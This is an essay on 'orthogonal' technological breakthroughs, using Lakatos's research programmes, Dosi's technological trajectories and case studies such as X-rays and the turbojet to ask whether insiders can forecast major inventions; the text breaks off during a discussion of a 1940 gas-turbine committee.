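# Orthogonal technological breakthroughs and the limits of forecasting from within a research programme

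## The claim and the terms it depends on

The electric lamp grew out of work on electricity, not out of improvements to candles. A candle maker could spend a lifetime on purer wax and steadier wicks without getting any closer to a glowing filament.

Many writers hold that major inventions tend to come from work unrelated to the prevailing line of research, so the people in that line cannot forecast them. Some also conclude that nobody, however capable, could map technology in advance. The question matters to any planner, meaning any agent, from a funding committee to an advanced AI, that chooses research by forecasting where it leads. If the claim holds for every forecaster, such planning fails where the stakes are highest. If it holds only for people who look at a problem from inside one field, looking at more fields may remove much of the difficulty.

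An invention of this sort is an orthogonal breakthrough, meaning a major advance that further progress along a given line of research would not have brought closer. This definition depends heavily on what counts as a line of research, and the philosophy of science offers the best-developed account of that.

### Research programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that scientists often keep a theory that observations contradict because they work within research programmes. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he described a programme as a set of methodological rules about which paths of research to avoid and which to pursue.

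The rules about what to avoid protect the programme's "hard core", a few assumptions that its members agree not to give up. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) gave the example of Newtonian physics, whose core is the three laws of mechanics and the law of gravitation. To predict where Mars will be tonight, an astronomer also needs assumptions about the positions, masses and velocities of the bodies involved. Lakatos called such additional assumptions the "protective belt".

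The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that a research programme's core and its additional assumptions jointly predict an observation. If astronomers do not see what was predicted, the core and the assumptions are not both true, but logic alone does not show which is false. Members of the programme follow a standing rule of keeping the core and changing the assumptions. When a planet strays from its calculated path, a Newtonian rechecks his assumptions about how the atmosphere bends light, or supposes an unseen planet and calculates its mass and position.

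The rules about what to pursue matter more for forecasting. Lakatos illustrated them with the order in which Newton developed his model of the planets. Newton began with a fixed, point-like sun and a single point-like planet. His third law ruled that model out, since the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets while ignoring the forces between them, replaced the points with balls, and set the balls spinning. After that he included the forces between planets and went on to bulging planets. Difficulties in the theory, rather than observations, prompted the early changes. Lakatos concluded that most, if not all, of Newton's puzzles were foreseeable from the first crude model, and that Newton and his colleagues no doubt foresaw them.

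Members of a research programme know a good deal about what they will do next, often including which of their present models they will discard and roughly what will replace them. Anyone who claims that insiders cannot forecast has to account for this. Lakatos did accept that surprises are bound to occur and that a rival may eventually overthrow the whole programme. For example, Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newtonians could explain only by supposing that another large body was pulling on it. Looking for another mass was a sound rule that had worked elsewhere, but in this case none existed. Astronomers knew of the discrepancy for decades without finding such a body, and kept Newton's theory until Einstein's arrived.

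A research programme, as this report uses the term, is a line of work whose members share assumptions, methods and a measure of progress, which guide what they try next. This sense is wider than Lakatos's, because inventors rarely defend a hard core in his strict sense, and it covers candle making as well as celestial mechanics. An insider forecast uses the assumptions and measures of one such programme.

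### Paradigms and trajectories in engineering

The economist Giovanni Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, applied the idea to technology. He proposed that engineers work under technological paradigms, which he described as research programmes, and that these play much the same role in engineering as scientific paradigms do in science. Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, later explained that members of a field working under a paradigm share a definition of the problems worth solving, a view of what users need, the scientific principles to draw on, and criteria for judging one design better than another. The shared criteria matter most for forecasting, because they determine which numbers engineers try to improve.

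A technological trajectory is a long run of improvement in a fairly constant direction. *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1995) lists wing load, take-off weight, speed and range among the characteristics to track for aeroplanes. According to Dosi and Nelson, civil and military aircraft followed two distinct trajectories, each showing steady improvement on logarithmic scales in the trade-offs between such quantities.

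Regularity of this kind makes insider forecasts possible. A common form is the learning curve, p = αX^β, where p is usually the cost of one unit, X is the number of units produced so far, and α and β are constants for a given technology. When costs fall, β is negative, and each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^β. If β is −0.32, every doubling cuts the unit cost by about a fifth, whether total output goes from one thousand to two thousand or from one million to two million. Someone who has fitted the curve can estimate the cost of the ten-millionth unit. Dosi and Nelson accept that trajectories reduce uncertainty in this way, but they deny that extending one gives an unbiased estimate of the time and money needed to reach the projected point.

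The curve also does not account for a change of paradigm. Engineers who worked on thermionic valves (vacuum tubes) tracked heat loss, vacuum, size and reliability. With the solid-state components that followed, heat loss mattered relatively less and miniaturisation far more. An engineer who correctly extrapolated every trend in valve technology would therefore have made accurate forecasts only about valves.

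Dosi and Nelson call progress along a trajectory "normal" however large or fast it is, and reserve "radical" for innovations that accompany a change of paradigm. By that usage, the enormous growth in transistors per chip is normal progress, so size alone does not make a breakthrough orthogonal.

Cimoli and Dosi describe learning as local, because people explore near the techniques they already use, and cumulative, because they build on past experience of production and innovation. These habits make an engineering programme productive, but they also tend to leave its members with little knowledge of the distant work that might one day replace it.

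### The technology tree

A trajectory follows one technology, but explaining where inventions come from requires a picture of many at once. A familiar example is the technology tree, a map with arrows from each technology to those it helped make possible. The idea goes back to the board game Civilization (1980), and Sid Meier's video game of the same name (1991) made it famous. Players research one technology to unlock the next, from primitive tools to the space age. Critics object that this makes technological progress look linear and predetermined.

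Étienne Fortier-Dubois, a writer who has built a tree of real technologies, grants the objection in an essay for the magazine Asterisk, but attributes the fault mostly to the needs of game design. He argues that technologies do descend from one another, although the precise name for the resulting structure is a directed acyclic graph. It is directed because each link runs from an earlier technology to a later one, and acyclic because no invention is its own ancestor. In a strict tree, every item except the root has exactly one parent, but real inventions often have more. The punch card, for example, which silk weavers around Lyon used to program their looms, combined the technologies of paper and musical organs.

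The number of links in the map supports the same point. When Fortier-Dubois described it, the historical tech tree held over 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, and more than 1,700 links. *Historical Tech Tree* (Downes, 2025) gives 1,919 technologies and 2,239 links. A strict tree of 1,919 items has 1,918 links, one for every item except the root, so at least 321 of the links must run to a technology that already has another parent.

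Some of the links connect very different trades. In 1874 the astronomer Pierre Janssen borrowed the rotating mechanism of Samuel Colt's revolver for a camera that could take photographs of the transit of Venus in quick succession. His device inspired the physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey to build a "photographic gun". Thomas Edison met Marey in Paris in 1889, and two years later Edison and William Dickson had a film camera. Fortier-Dubois thinks it likely that Marey's design influenced theirs, though nobody knows what the two men discussed. Gunsmiths who wanted a faster rate of fire were not working towards the cinema. Gas lighting, which competed with candles before the electric lamp did, has a similar history. The first balloon flights near Paris in 1783 set off a search for light gases, which led Jean-Pierre Minckelers in Leuven to make gas from coal and, in 1785, to try it for lighting.

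Such stories show that these links exist, but they are poor evidence of how common the links are, because Fortier-Dubois chose them for being surprising. His rules for building the map also limit what anyone can count from it. He worked by hand, mainly from Wikipedia, and generally included a technology if it had its own page there, but left out most improvements that only adjust an existing design. Members of a programme spend most of their time on such small improvements, so the map omits much of the progress that comes from inside it.

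Fortier-Dubois does not believe that anyone can extrapolate from the tree to the next big technology. The project's own description, reproduced in OEG Connect's *Historical Tech Tree*, disclaims prediction "except in the weak sense" that knowing history can improve one's model of the world. He compares the tree with political history, which does not necessarily help people predict current events. This is more an analogy than an argument, but the structure of the graph supports him. Its links record connections that inventors have already made. The 1,919 technologies form about 1.84 million possible pairs, and nothing on the map shows which pairs are worth combining next or which components have yet to be invented. Some other method might supply that information, but the tree is not evidence either way.

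### Three claims in one

The claim about unrelated breakthroughs is really three claims, and they need different evidence.

Origin claim: major inventions often come from work unrelated to the prevailing research programme.

Forecasting claim: insiders therefore cannot foresee those inventions.

Planning claim: therefore no planner could map technology in advance.

Each "therefore" relies on an unstated premise. For the step from origin to forecasting, it is that people inside a programme can foresee only what the programme itself will produce. For the step from forecasting to planning, it is that every planner is in the position of an insider. The wording also gets stronger, moving from "often" to "cannot" and from the members of one field to every possible agent.

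Lakatos discusses a case from the history of chemistry that shows how both steps can fail. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, with hydrogen as the unit. Chlorine's measured weight was 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and spent decades on better methods of purification. But ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes, atoms that differ in weight but behave alike in chemical reactions. The figure of 35.5 is an average, so chemical purification could not have revealed the whole numbers behind it. The origin claim is true of this case, because Ernest Rutherford's school supplied the missing idea after 1910 as what Lakatos calls a "side-result" of progress in a distant research programme.

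Yet William Crookes, a chemist who worked within Prout's programme, suggested in 1886 that some atomic weights were mean values, and in 1888 he indicated that the solution lay in a new boundary between the physical and the chemical. His theories of how to separate the components were false, and Lakatos describes the anticipation as merely philosophical. Crookes could not have said who would find the answer or when, but he anticipated its general form, which is more than an insider could do if the forecasting claim were true.

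The planning claim would not follow even if Crookes had written nothing and no chemist had foreseen anything. In 1871 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell remarked that if some molecules of hydrogen were slightly heavier than others, physicists had the means to separate them. He thought that no such separation could be done, and inferred that the molecules must all be alike. A planner who had read both Maxwell's remark and the chemists' reports of fractional atomic weights would have had some reason to fund a serious attempt at physical separation, perhaps with the powerful centrifuges that Lakatos faults Prout's followers for never trying to build. No such planner existed, and the connection is surely easier to see now than it was in 1871. But the possibility is enough to make the inference invalid, because someone who reads the work of two programmes may notice something that the members of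 either have missed.

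## What makes a breakthrough orthogonal

An advance is orthogonal to a line of work when the work can succeed on its own terms without bringing the advance any closer. For example, Prout's followers got better at purifying chlorine, which was progress by their own standard, but it brought them no closer to discovering isotopes.

### The geometric picture

In mathematics, "orthogonal" means "at right angles". We can represent every possible state of technology as a point in space, with today's state at the origin. The members of a programme move in the direction that their shared measure counts as improvement, given by the unit vector u. The advance lies at another point, b. The component of b along u, written b·u, is the length of b times the cosine of the angle between them. At a right angle the cosine is zero, so movement along u has no component towards the advance.

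Suppose the advance is 10 units away. If the angle is 60 degrees, the component is 5, and after 5 units of progress the remaining distance has fallen to about 8.7, so the programme's work has helped even though it will never reach the advance. At a right angle, the same 5 units of progress leave the advance about 11.2 units away. At a wider angle, the component is negative and the first step already leads away from the advance. The term "orthogonal breakthrough" covers this case too, because it applies whenever further progress would not have brought the advance closer.

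In *Exploring Uncharted Territory*, Kneeland, Schilling and Aharonson (2020) built a rough version of such a space from US patents. They described each patent by which of 9,864 technical subclasses it belonged to, and counted two patents as one step apart if they differed in a single subclass. They examined 1,535,878 patents applied for between 1990 and 2000, of which 120,957 (7.9%) were at least two steps from every earlier patent. The most remote of these "outliers" was 18 steps from the nearest earlier patent.

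These figures measure distance, but orthogonality concerns direction. Kneeland and colleagues propose long search paths as one way to reach remote positions, and an inventor who continues in the same direction for long enough may end up far from all earlier patents without leaving the programme. Nobody has defined axes for plotting the direction of candle making either, so real cases have to be judged by questions that a historian can check.

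### Four questions

Purpose: were the people who made the advance trying to do something other than what the programme's members wanted to do?

Knowledge: did they rely on knowledge that the programme's members did not use?

People: did they work outside the programme?

Measure: did they judge their results by a different measure of performance?

The electric lamp shows why the answers should not count equally. Its inventors wanted to produce light, as candle makers did, so the answer to the question about purpose is no. But they relied on knowledge of electricity, which no candle maker needed, and they worried about how long a filament would last rather than how steadily a wick would burn. The lamp is therefore orthogonal to candle making despite the shared purpose.

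Knowledge deserves the most weight, because a programme brings an advance closer mainly by producing results that the advance needs. The measure comes next, because members use it to decide what to try and tend to abandon anything that scores badly. Purpose and people are weaker signs, since two groups can pursue the same goal by unconnected routes, and a member of a programme can abandon its methods without changing jobs. A breakthrough is clearly orthogonal if all four answers are yes, and is not orthogonal if all four are no. If the answers are mixed, one has to return to the definition and ask whether more of the same work would have produced the missing piece.

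Because of the word "further" in the definition, an advance can draw heavily on what a programme has already achieved and still be orthogonal to what its members would have done next.

### Orthogonal to which programme?

A breakthrough is orthogonal only relative to a particular research programme. The discovery of isotopes, for example, was orthogonal to the purification of chlorine but a fairly direct result of research on radioactivity.

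Whether a breakthrough counts as orthogonal can depend on how broadly the research programme is defined. *Serendipity* (Yaqub, 2016) recounts how Irving Langmuir discovered the gas-filled lamp. He let various gases into the bulb to see how much worse they made the lamp, instead of trying to improve the vacuum, and found lamps that performed better. The discovery lay in the opposite direction from work on better vacuums, but it was an ordinary success for work on better filament lamps.

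Whether a breakthrough counts as orthogonal depends on how broadly the programme is named, so one could cheat by choosing the name to fit the desired answer. If the programme is "lighting", even the electric lamp is a direct result of it, and if it is "beeswax candles", a candle made of another wax may look orthogonal. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, adopt a useful definition of a technological domain as a set of artefacts that fulfil a specific function by using a recognisable body of knowledge. Candles and electric lamps share a function but not a body of knowledge, so they belong to different domains. A programme should be named by its domain and the measure of progress its members used at the time, before looking up where the breakthrough came from. Work on better vacuums then counts as a separate programme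 only if the people who did it judged lamps by their vacuum.

### Neighbouring ideas

The term "orthogonal" describes the path that led to a breakthrough. Several established terms sound similar, but most of them describe either how new an invention is or its later effects on the world.

*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) defines a radical innovation as one based on a different set of engineering and scientific principles from the existing product. For a maker of ceiling fans, a better blade is an incremental innovation, while central air conditioning, which uses compressors and refrigerants, is a radical one. This definition compares two products, regardless of how people found the new principles, and people sometimes find them by continuing the old programme. *The structure of invention* (Arthur, 2007) describes inventions that begin with a need that existing methods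 do not meet, which forces a search for a new principle. If the programme's own work exposed the limit of those methods and guided the search, the result is radical but not orthogonal.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr coined "macroinvention" for a radically new idea with no clear precedent. An orthogonal breakthrough can have precedents, as long as they lie outside the named programme. Even radical inventions usually seem to have precedents. *The technological origins of radical inventions* (2010), a study of 157 patents, found that radical inventions drew on existing knowledge more than other inventions did, and from more domains.

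Macroinventions also do not have to come from outsiders, although the historian Robert Allen had suggested that they do. Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero (2021), in *Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution*, ranked 13,070 English patents from 1700 to 1850 by quality and found that the macroinventions among them came mostly from professional engineers, not from people whose occupations were unrelated to the invention's trade. This is good evidence against the idea that macroinventions came mainly from lone amateurs, but it does not settle whether the inventors were outsiders, because a gas engineer who patents a gas lamp is still an outsider to the candle trade.

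Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson call a change "competence-destroying" if it makes the skills of established firms obsolete. The term describes a change by its effect, and an orthogonal breakthrough may have the opposite effect. X-rays, for example, came out of physics and made surgeons' skills more useful.

In Clayton Christensen's sense, disruptive innovation happens when a company starts with a cheaper, inferior product and improves it until the incumbents' customers switch, which drives prices down. Christensen and two co-authors, quoted by the World Economic Forum (2016), contrast this with "sustaining" improvements for a firm's most profitable customers, and say that these improvements may be major breakthroughs. Neither definition depends on where the technology came from. Henderson and Clark describe how Sony entered the American market with small transistor radios that RCA had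 thought inferior, using technology licensed from RCA. RCA's engineers had already built a prototype of such a radio, so the necessary knowledge was part of the company's own research.

Thomas Kuhn's paradigm shift is a change in the framework a whole field shares. In *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?*, Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues (2026) break the idea down into impact, novelty and a break with the past. Using patents by members of the US National Inventors Hall of Fame, they found that the weakest of the three determines whether a discovery counts as paradigm shifting, so a huge impact cannot make up for modest novelty. An orthogonal breakthrough need not break with any theory. The electric lamp, for example, was orthogonal to candle making but did not refute what candle makers believed about wax.

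### Serendipity and exaptation

Serendipity, or unexpected and beneficial discovery, is the easiest of these ideas to confuse with orthogonality. Yaqub began with 118 examples from the archive of the sociologist Robert K. Merton and sorted them into four types, according to whether the researchers had a defined problem in mind and what sort of problem the discovery solved.

| Type | What the researchers sought | What the discovery solved | Example |
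|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | A solution to a defined problem | A different problem | Viagra, which Pfizer was developing for angina |
| Mertonian | A solution to a defined problem | That same problem, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear's heat-resistant rubber |
| Bushian | Nothing in particular | A problem that already existed | Saccharin, from general research on sugar |
| Stephanian | Nothing in particular | A problem that came up later | Safety glass, from a dropped flask whose pieces stayed together |

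The boundaries between the types are blurry. The chemist who discovered saccharin had a broad remit, but a sugar importer had set up the research, which makes it look more targeted. Yaqub also required only that the stories be plausible, and Merton thought some of them were legends. The types are useful for sorting cases, but they cannot show how common each one is.

A breakthrough can be orthogonal without being serendipitous, because serendipity depends on what the discoverers expected and orthogonality depends on where some programme was heading. The inventors of the electric lamp, for example, found what they were looking for, but the lamp was still orthogonal to candle making. For anyone who was already working on the problem that the discovery solved, Walpolian, Bushian and Stephanian discoveries all meet the purpose criterion, while Mertonian discoveries usually do not.

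Exaptation, a term from evolutionary biology, means putting an existing thing to a new use. Doctors were prescribing minoxidil for high blood pressure when it turned out to restore hair. For baldness researchers, this was an exaptation and probably also an orthogonal breakthrough. But researchers can also look for exaptations deliberately, as part of a programme. In the 1920s Gerhard Domagk and others took jobs testing synthetic dyes against disease, and they found some that killed bacteria. This was a new use for an old product, which is what the testing was meant to find.

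### Two hard cases

Goodyear had been searching for ten years for a way to make rubber withstand heat when he accidentally let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove, producing vulcanised rubber. Relative to his own programme, all four answers are no, even though the accident seems to have come from nowhere when viewed in isolation. He wanted heat-resistant rubber, was working with familiar materials, made the discovery himself, and judged the result by the same test as before. Further work on the programme also made the accident more likely, because someone who spends a decade mixing things into rubber has many more chances to heat the right mixture by accident.

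So vulcanisation was not orthogonal to Goodyear's search, although he could not have predicted the date or the recipe. This makes surprise a poor test of whether a breakthrough is orthogonal. An insider forecast can fail because the answer lies in another field, or because insiders are looking in the right place but don't know how long the search will take. Only the first kind of failure supports the claim about unrelated breakthroughs.

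Teflon poses the opposite difficulty. Roy Plunkett was looking for a non-toxic refrigerant when he discovered a polymer that was too expensive to have any use. Later the developers of the atomic bomb needed gaskets that could resist the corrosive gas from which they produced uranium-235, and Teflon worked. Few projects have been more deliberate than the atomic bomb, so it is unclear whether its breakthrough in gaskets was orthogonal.

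Whether Teflon was orthogonal to the work on uranium depends on which advance one means. The material itself was orthogonal, since the answer to all four questions is yes: Plunkett had a different purpose, used the chemistry of refrigerants, did not belong to the project and was not testing for resistance to uranium hexafluoride. The Teflon gasket was a direct result of the project, whose engineers knew what property they needed and found a substance that had it. A claim that an advance is orthogonal must therefore specify the advance as precisely as the programme. The same distinction applies to DNA microarrays, devices for testing trial drugs, which according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation* rely on semiconductors, fluorescent dye and nucleotides. Drug researchers would not have arrived at semiconductors by testing more drugs, but they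 could plan to combine the three.

### The charge of hindsight

People call a breakthrough orthogonal only after it has happened. If they use the term for whatever surprised the experts, the claim that experts cannot foresee orthogonal breakthroughs is true by definition. Danneels raises related questions in *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered* about how Christensen's followers define disruptive technology and use the theory to predict.

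There is something to this. Funk and Owen-Smith (2012), in *A Dynamic Network Approach to Breakthrough Innovation*, argue that one cannot read an invention's effects from its features at the time of its creation. They score how far a patent displaces the work it builds on with an index that comes to

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c),

where a is the number of later patents that cite the invention but none of its predecessors, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only the predecessors. If a is 6 and b and c are each 2, D is 0.4, and the invention seems to be displacing what came before. If ten more patents then cite both, D falls to −0.3, and the same invention now seems to reinforce its predecessors. Nothing about the invention has changed in the meantime.

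But only the "breakthrough" part of "orthogonal breakthrough" can't be judged until the outcome is known. Dahlin and Behrens (2005), in *When is an invention really radical?*, divide their definition of a radical invention in the same way. One can judge an invention's novelty and uniqueness before it reaches the market, but its influence on later technology only afterwards. Their criteria picked out 6 of 581 tennis-racket patents, including the oversized and wide-body rackets, which industry experts regard as radical.

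The four questions need no hindsight, because they can be answered from records made before the breakthrough. Textbooks and trade journals show what a programme's members knew and which numbers they tried to improve. Citations and patent classes show what knowledge an inventor used, and the inventor's earlier patents show which domains they had worked in. *Inventors' explorations across technology domains* reports that inventors who entered a new domain were 250 times more likely to choose one highly related to their previous patents than an unrelated one. Inventors therefore rarely move into unrelated domains, and it would be worth explaining if those who do accounted for even a modest share of breakthroughs.

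Purpose is the hardest to establish. Yaqub points out that a grant proposal reflects what the applicant thought would win funding, which may differ from what the applicant planned to do. Published papers leave out dead ends, and discoverers sometimes remember a hunch that nobody can verify. Laboratory notebooks and letters are probably better evidence where they survive.

The choice of cases can still introduce hindsight bias. Someone who collects famous surprises and then applies the four questions to them will often answer yes. A fairer test would choose breakthroughs by impact alone and also count the unrelated work that had no impact. The outlier patents give some idea of how much of that work there may be. They received 20.8 citations each on average, against 17.0 for other patents, which is a real difference but much too small to predict which of the 120,957 would matter.

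## Five inventions tested against the definition

Writers who argue that breakthroughs come from outside the prevailing research programme often point to X-rays, the turbojet, the laser and the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity. The transistor is a useful fifth case because a large company set out to find it.

Five famous cases can show whether such examples fit the definition and whether insiders missed them for the reason claimed, but not how often breakthroughs are orthogonal. Each verdict below is relative to the earlier line of work that served the same need.

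| Invention | Prevailing programme | Different purpose? | Different knowledge? | Outsiders? | Different measure? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray imaging | Diagnosis by touch, probe and incision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Orthogonal |
| Turbojet | Piston engines for aircraft | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mixed |
| Laser | Telephone transmission by wire and radio | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Orthogonal to cables, not to microwave physics |
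| GLP-1 drugs | Appetite-suppressing drugs | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Orthogonal to earlier obesity drugs, not to diabetes research |
| Transistor | Vacuum tubes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Orthogonal, but foreseen in outline |

### X-ray imaging

In 1890, doctors looked for a bullet or a fracture by feeling for it, pushing in a probe or cutting the patient open. Anaesthetics and antiseptics were making surgery safer, but this progress did not lead towards a picture of the inside of an unopened body.

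Asterisk traces that picture back to a physics curiosity, the Geissler tube of the 1850s, which was made of blown glass and filled with gas that lit up in colours when a current ran through it. Physicists who pumped out most of the gas discovered cathode rays, which later turned out to be electrons. In November 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was studying these rays in Würzburg, with black card around his tube, when he noticed a fluorescent screen glowing farther away than cathode rays could travel through air. He spent several weeks testing which materials would stop the new rays, and before the end of the year he had photographed the bones in his wife's hand.

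For surgical diagnosis, the answer to all four questions is yes. Röntgen was not trying to help surgeons, used physics they had no reason to learn, did not belong to their profession and did not judge his work by its effect on patients.

Surgeons do not seem to have made any forecast on the subject. Works in Progress' *Innovation is not linear* (2020) quotes the economist Richard Nelson, who seriously doubted that scientists looking for a way to examine the inner organs would ever have discovered X-rays. This is a thought experiment rather than a record of an actual failure, but it is convincing because medicine before 1895 gave such a group no reason to spend money on glowing tubes.

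More cathode-ray research, by contrast, was likely to reveal X-rays sooner or later, because anyone who ran a well-evacuated tube at a high enough voltage was producing them, whether they knew it or not. In 1890 Arthur Goodspeed and William Jennings accidentally made an X-ray image in Philadelphia, but could not explain it until they heard of Röntgen's discovery. Ten years of mixing things into rubber had made Goodyear's accident more likely in the same way. X-rays surprised both surgeons and physicists, but they were orthogonal only to the surgeons' work.

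### The turbojet

Before the Second World War, many experts expected better aircraft engines to come from small improvements to the parts of the piston engine. According to NASA's (2023) history of its engine laboratory in Cleveland, designers added cylinders to make aircraft faster. They also added superchargers, which compress the air entering the engine, so that aircraft could fly higher, where the air is thin. The extra parts made cooling harder, so designers added intercoolers. Engineers at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the American government body that later became NASA, studied the shape of cooling fins and the baffles that guided air around each cylinder.

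In 1933 one insider, Roy Fedden of the Bristol Aeroplane Company, wrote that he did not expect any radical change from this type of engine, and that if one came it would probably appear in cars first. About two years later, Vladimir Pavlecka, who ran structural research at Douglas Aircraft, proposed a gas turbine. Douglas sent the idea to the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, which passed it on to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982), engineers at both places agreed that the turbine would not work and would have no use even if it did.

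Edgar Buckingham of the US Bureau of Standards made the most influential and most careful forecast in 1923. He calculated that at 250 miles per hour a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a piston engine with a propeller, and he saw "no prospect whatsoever" that it would ever have practical value, even for military use. *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a history of jet research at the NACA's Langley laboratory, attributes his error to his assumptions, chiefly that an aircraft turbine would have to be as heavy as an industrial one. Nobody at the time was considering flying speeds above 250 miles per hour. But Buckingham had also found that the jet's disadvantage shrank as speed increased, which was a reason to repeat the calculation whenever aircraft became much faster.

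Frank Whittle began from the opposite end. In 1928, as a cadet in the Royal Air Force, he wrote a thesis on the future development of aircraft, and eighteen months later he thought of using a gas turbine to produce a jet. Whittle (1945), in *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine*, recalled that most people took the poor efficiency of existing turbines and compressors to be inevitable. He thought that big improvements were possible, and that flight offered three advantages that a turbine on the ground did not have:

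- Cold air at high altitude would leave more useful work over for a given maximum temperature.
- The aircraft's forward speed would do part of the compressing.
- The turbine had to extract only enough energy to drive the compressor, so its losses would affect only part of the expansion.

Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930. The Air Ministry turned him down because it thought a gas turbine would be too difficult to develop, and most of the companies he approached agreed. His first engine did not run until April 1937. In Germany, Hans von Ohain, who had studied physics at Göttingen, developed a turbojet independently. He believed that an engine that burned fuel continuously would be lighter and smoother than a piston engine. His engine powered the first flight of a jet aircraft in August 1939.

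### Failure foreseen by theory

The historian Edward Constant explained the invention of the turbojet by what he called a presumptive anomaly. This occurs when scientific theory implies that the existing system will fail under conditions it has not yet met, or that a very different system would do much better. It comes before the actual failures that normally show engineers a design has reached its limit.

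Engineers can calculate the speed at which a propeller will lose efficiency long before any aircraft flies that fast. The propeller's tips move forward with the aircraft and also around the hub, so their speed through the air is √(v² + r²), where v is the speed of the aircraft and r is the speed of the tips around the hub. If r is 270 metres per second and the aircraft flies at 200, or about 450 miles per hour, the tips move through the air at about 336. Drag rises sharply near the speed of sound, which is about 340 metres per second at sea level, and the propeller loses efficiency.

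In 1935, leading aerodynamicists met in Rome and seriously discussed flight at and above the speed of sound. Von Ohain later said this should have "scared the hell out of" the engine manufacturers, who took no notice.

Historians disagree about how much such reasoning influenced the inventors. NASA's history rejects Constant's account, finding little evidence that the behaviour of propeller tips influenced either Whittle or von Ohain. It credits their independence from car-engine traditions and their insight that a compressor and a turbine together suited flight. *Exploring Unknown Technology* gives aerodynamicists much more credit.

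Whittle's own account lies somewhere in between. The three advantages he gives are all reasons why a turbine would do well, and none is about propellers doing badly. But he designed his first engine for an aircraft that would fly at 500 miles per hour at around 70,000 feet, so he was reasoning about conditions that no existing aircraft could reach. This fits the part of Constant's definition about a different system doing much better. However, he was writing in 1945, when the jet engine was already known to work, and the target dates from the engine of the mid-1930s rather than the original patent.

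The availability of the theory matters more for the forecasting claim. Anyone who combined what aerodynamicists knew about speed with what engineers knew about engines had grounds to expect the piston engine to reach a limit. Some people at Langley did combine the two. In 1939 the aerodynamicist Eastman Jacobs had a colleague redo Buckingham's analysis for 500 miles per hour, and in April 1940 six staff members, including the chief of engine research, agreed that jet propulsion now looked promising.

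Even so, their design kept the piston engine, using it to drive a fan, and burned fuel in the air behind the fan. They knew nothing of the British and German turbojets, and the military ended the project in March 1943. They had correctly forecast that jets would become useful but had not predicted which kind.

### Was the turbojet orthogonal?

Like piston-engine designers, Whittle and von Ohain wanted aircraft to fly faster and higher. But they worked outside the engine industry, and they judged engines more by their simplicity and high-altitude performance than by their fuel consumption at the speeds aircraft then flew.

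The answer about knowledge is mixed. More research on cooling fins would not have brought the turbojet any closer, but a supercharger is a compressor, and both inventors chose the centrifugal type, which flings air outwards and was already common on piston engines. But Whittle aimed to raise the pressure about fourfold in one stage, and as far as he knew, nobody had exceeded two and a half times. In the United States, General Electric had spent years on turbosuperchargers, in which the engine's exhaust gases drive a turbine, and had developed alloys that could survive the heat. General Henry Arnold, the chief of the Army Air Corps, gave the company's turbosupercharger division the job of copying Whittle's engine.

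When Vannevar Bush, the chairman of the NACA, set up an American group on jet propulsion in 1941, he deliberately left out the piston-engine makers, which excluded their useful experience along with their assumptions. He brought in makers of steam turbines, who had assumptions of their own. They favoured the axial compressor, which pushes air through many rows of blades and was familiar from their work. It promised better performance and eventually prevailed, but the early versions vibrated and lost their blades. NASA's history suggests that the piston-engine companies would have been more likely to choose the simpler centrifugal design, because of their experience with superchargers.

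The turbojet only partly meets the definition, because superchargers belonged to the piston-engine programme and further progress on them would have brought the turbojet somewhat closer. Most insiders still failed to foresee it, so people can evidently miss an invention even while their own work is supplying some of its parts.

### The committee of 1940

Rosenberg's *Uncertainty and Technological Change* describes an apparently clear case of expert failure. In 1940, he writes, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines quite impractical for aircraft because they would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with slightly over one pound for existing engines. Within a year, the British were running a gas turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

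The committee was studying gas turbines for ships, and its June 1940 report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Investigation of possibilities of gas turbine for marine propulsion* (1940), went to the Secretary of the Navy. In *The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion*, two naval officers, Simpson and Sawyer (1950), explain that the Navy had asked for the study after one of its officers sent home an enthusiastic account of Swiss gas turbines. They add that the committee recommended building and testing one. The Navy agreed and ordered a 3,500-horsepower unit in December 1940.

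Weight matters much less in a ship. Simpson and Sawyer give about 16 pounds per horsepower as typical for a warship's steam machinery, so a gas turbine at 15 pounds would have been acceptable. The committee may also have commented on aircraft, which would explain Rosenberg's version. If so, it was extrapolating from machines that had to run for long periods, whereas an aircraft engine could be useful even if it lasted only 500 hours.

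The British figure of 0.4 pounds per horsepower also needs checking. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the engine in Britain's first jet aircraft, which flew in May 1941, weighed 623 pounds and produced 850 pounds of thrust. Horsepower is thrust in pounds times speed in miles per hour, divided by 375. At 334 miles per hour, which the aircraft reached at 5,000 feet, full thrust equals about 757 horsepower, or roughly 0.8 pounds of engine per horsepower. The aircraft would have had to fly at nearly 690 miles per hour to bring that down to 0.4. Rosenberg took his number from a 1941 Navy document, which may have used a different horsepower calculation or referred to a different engine.

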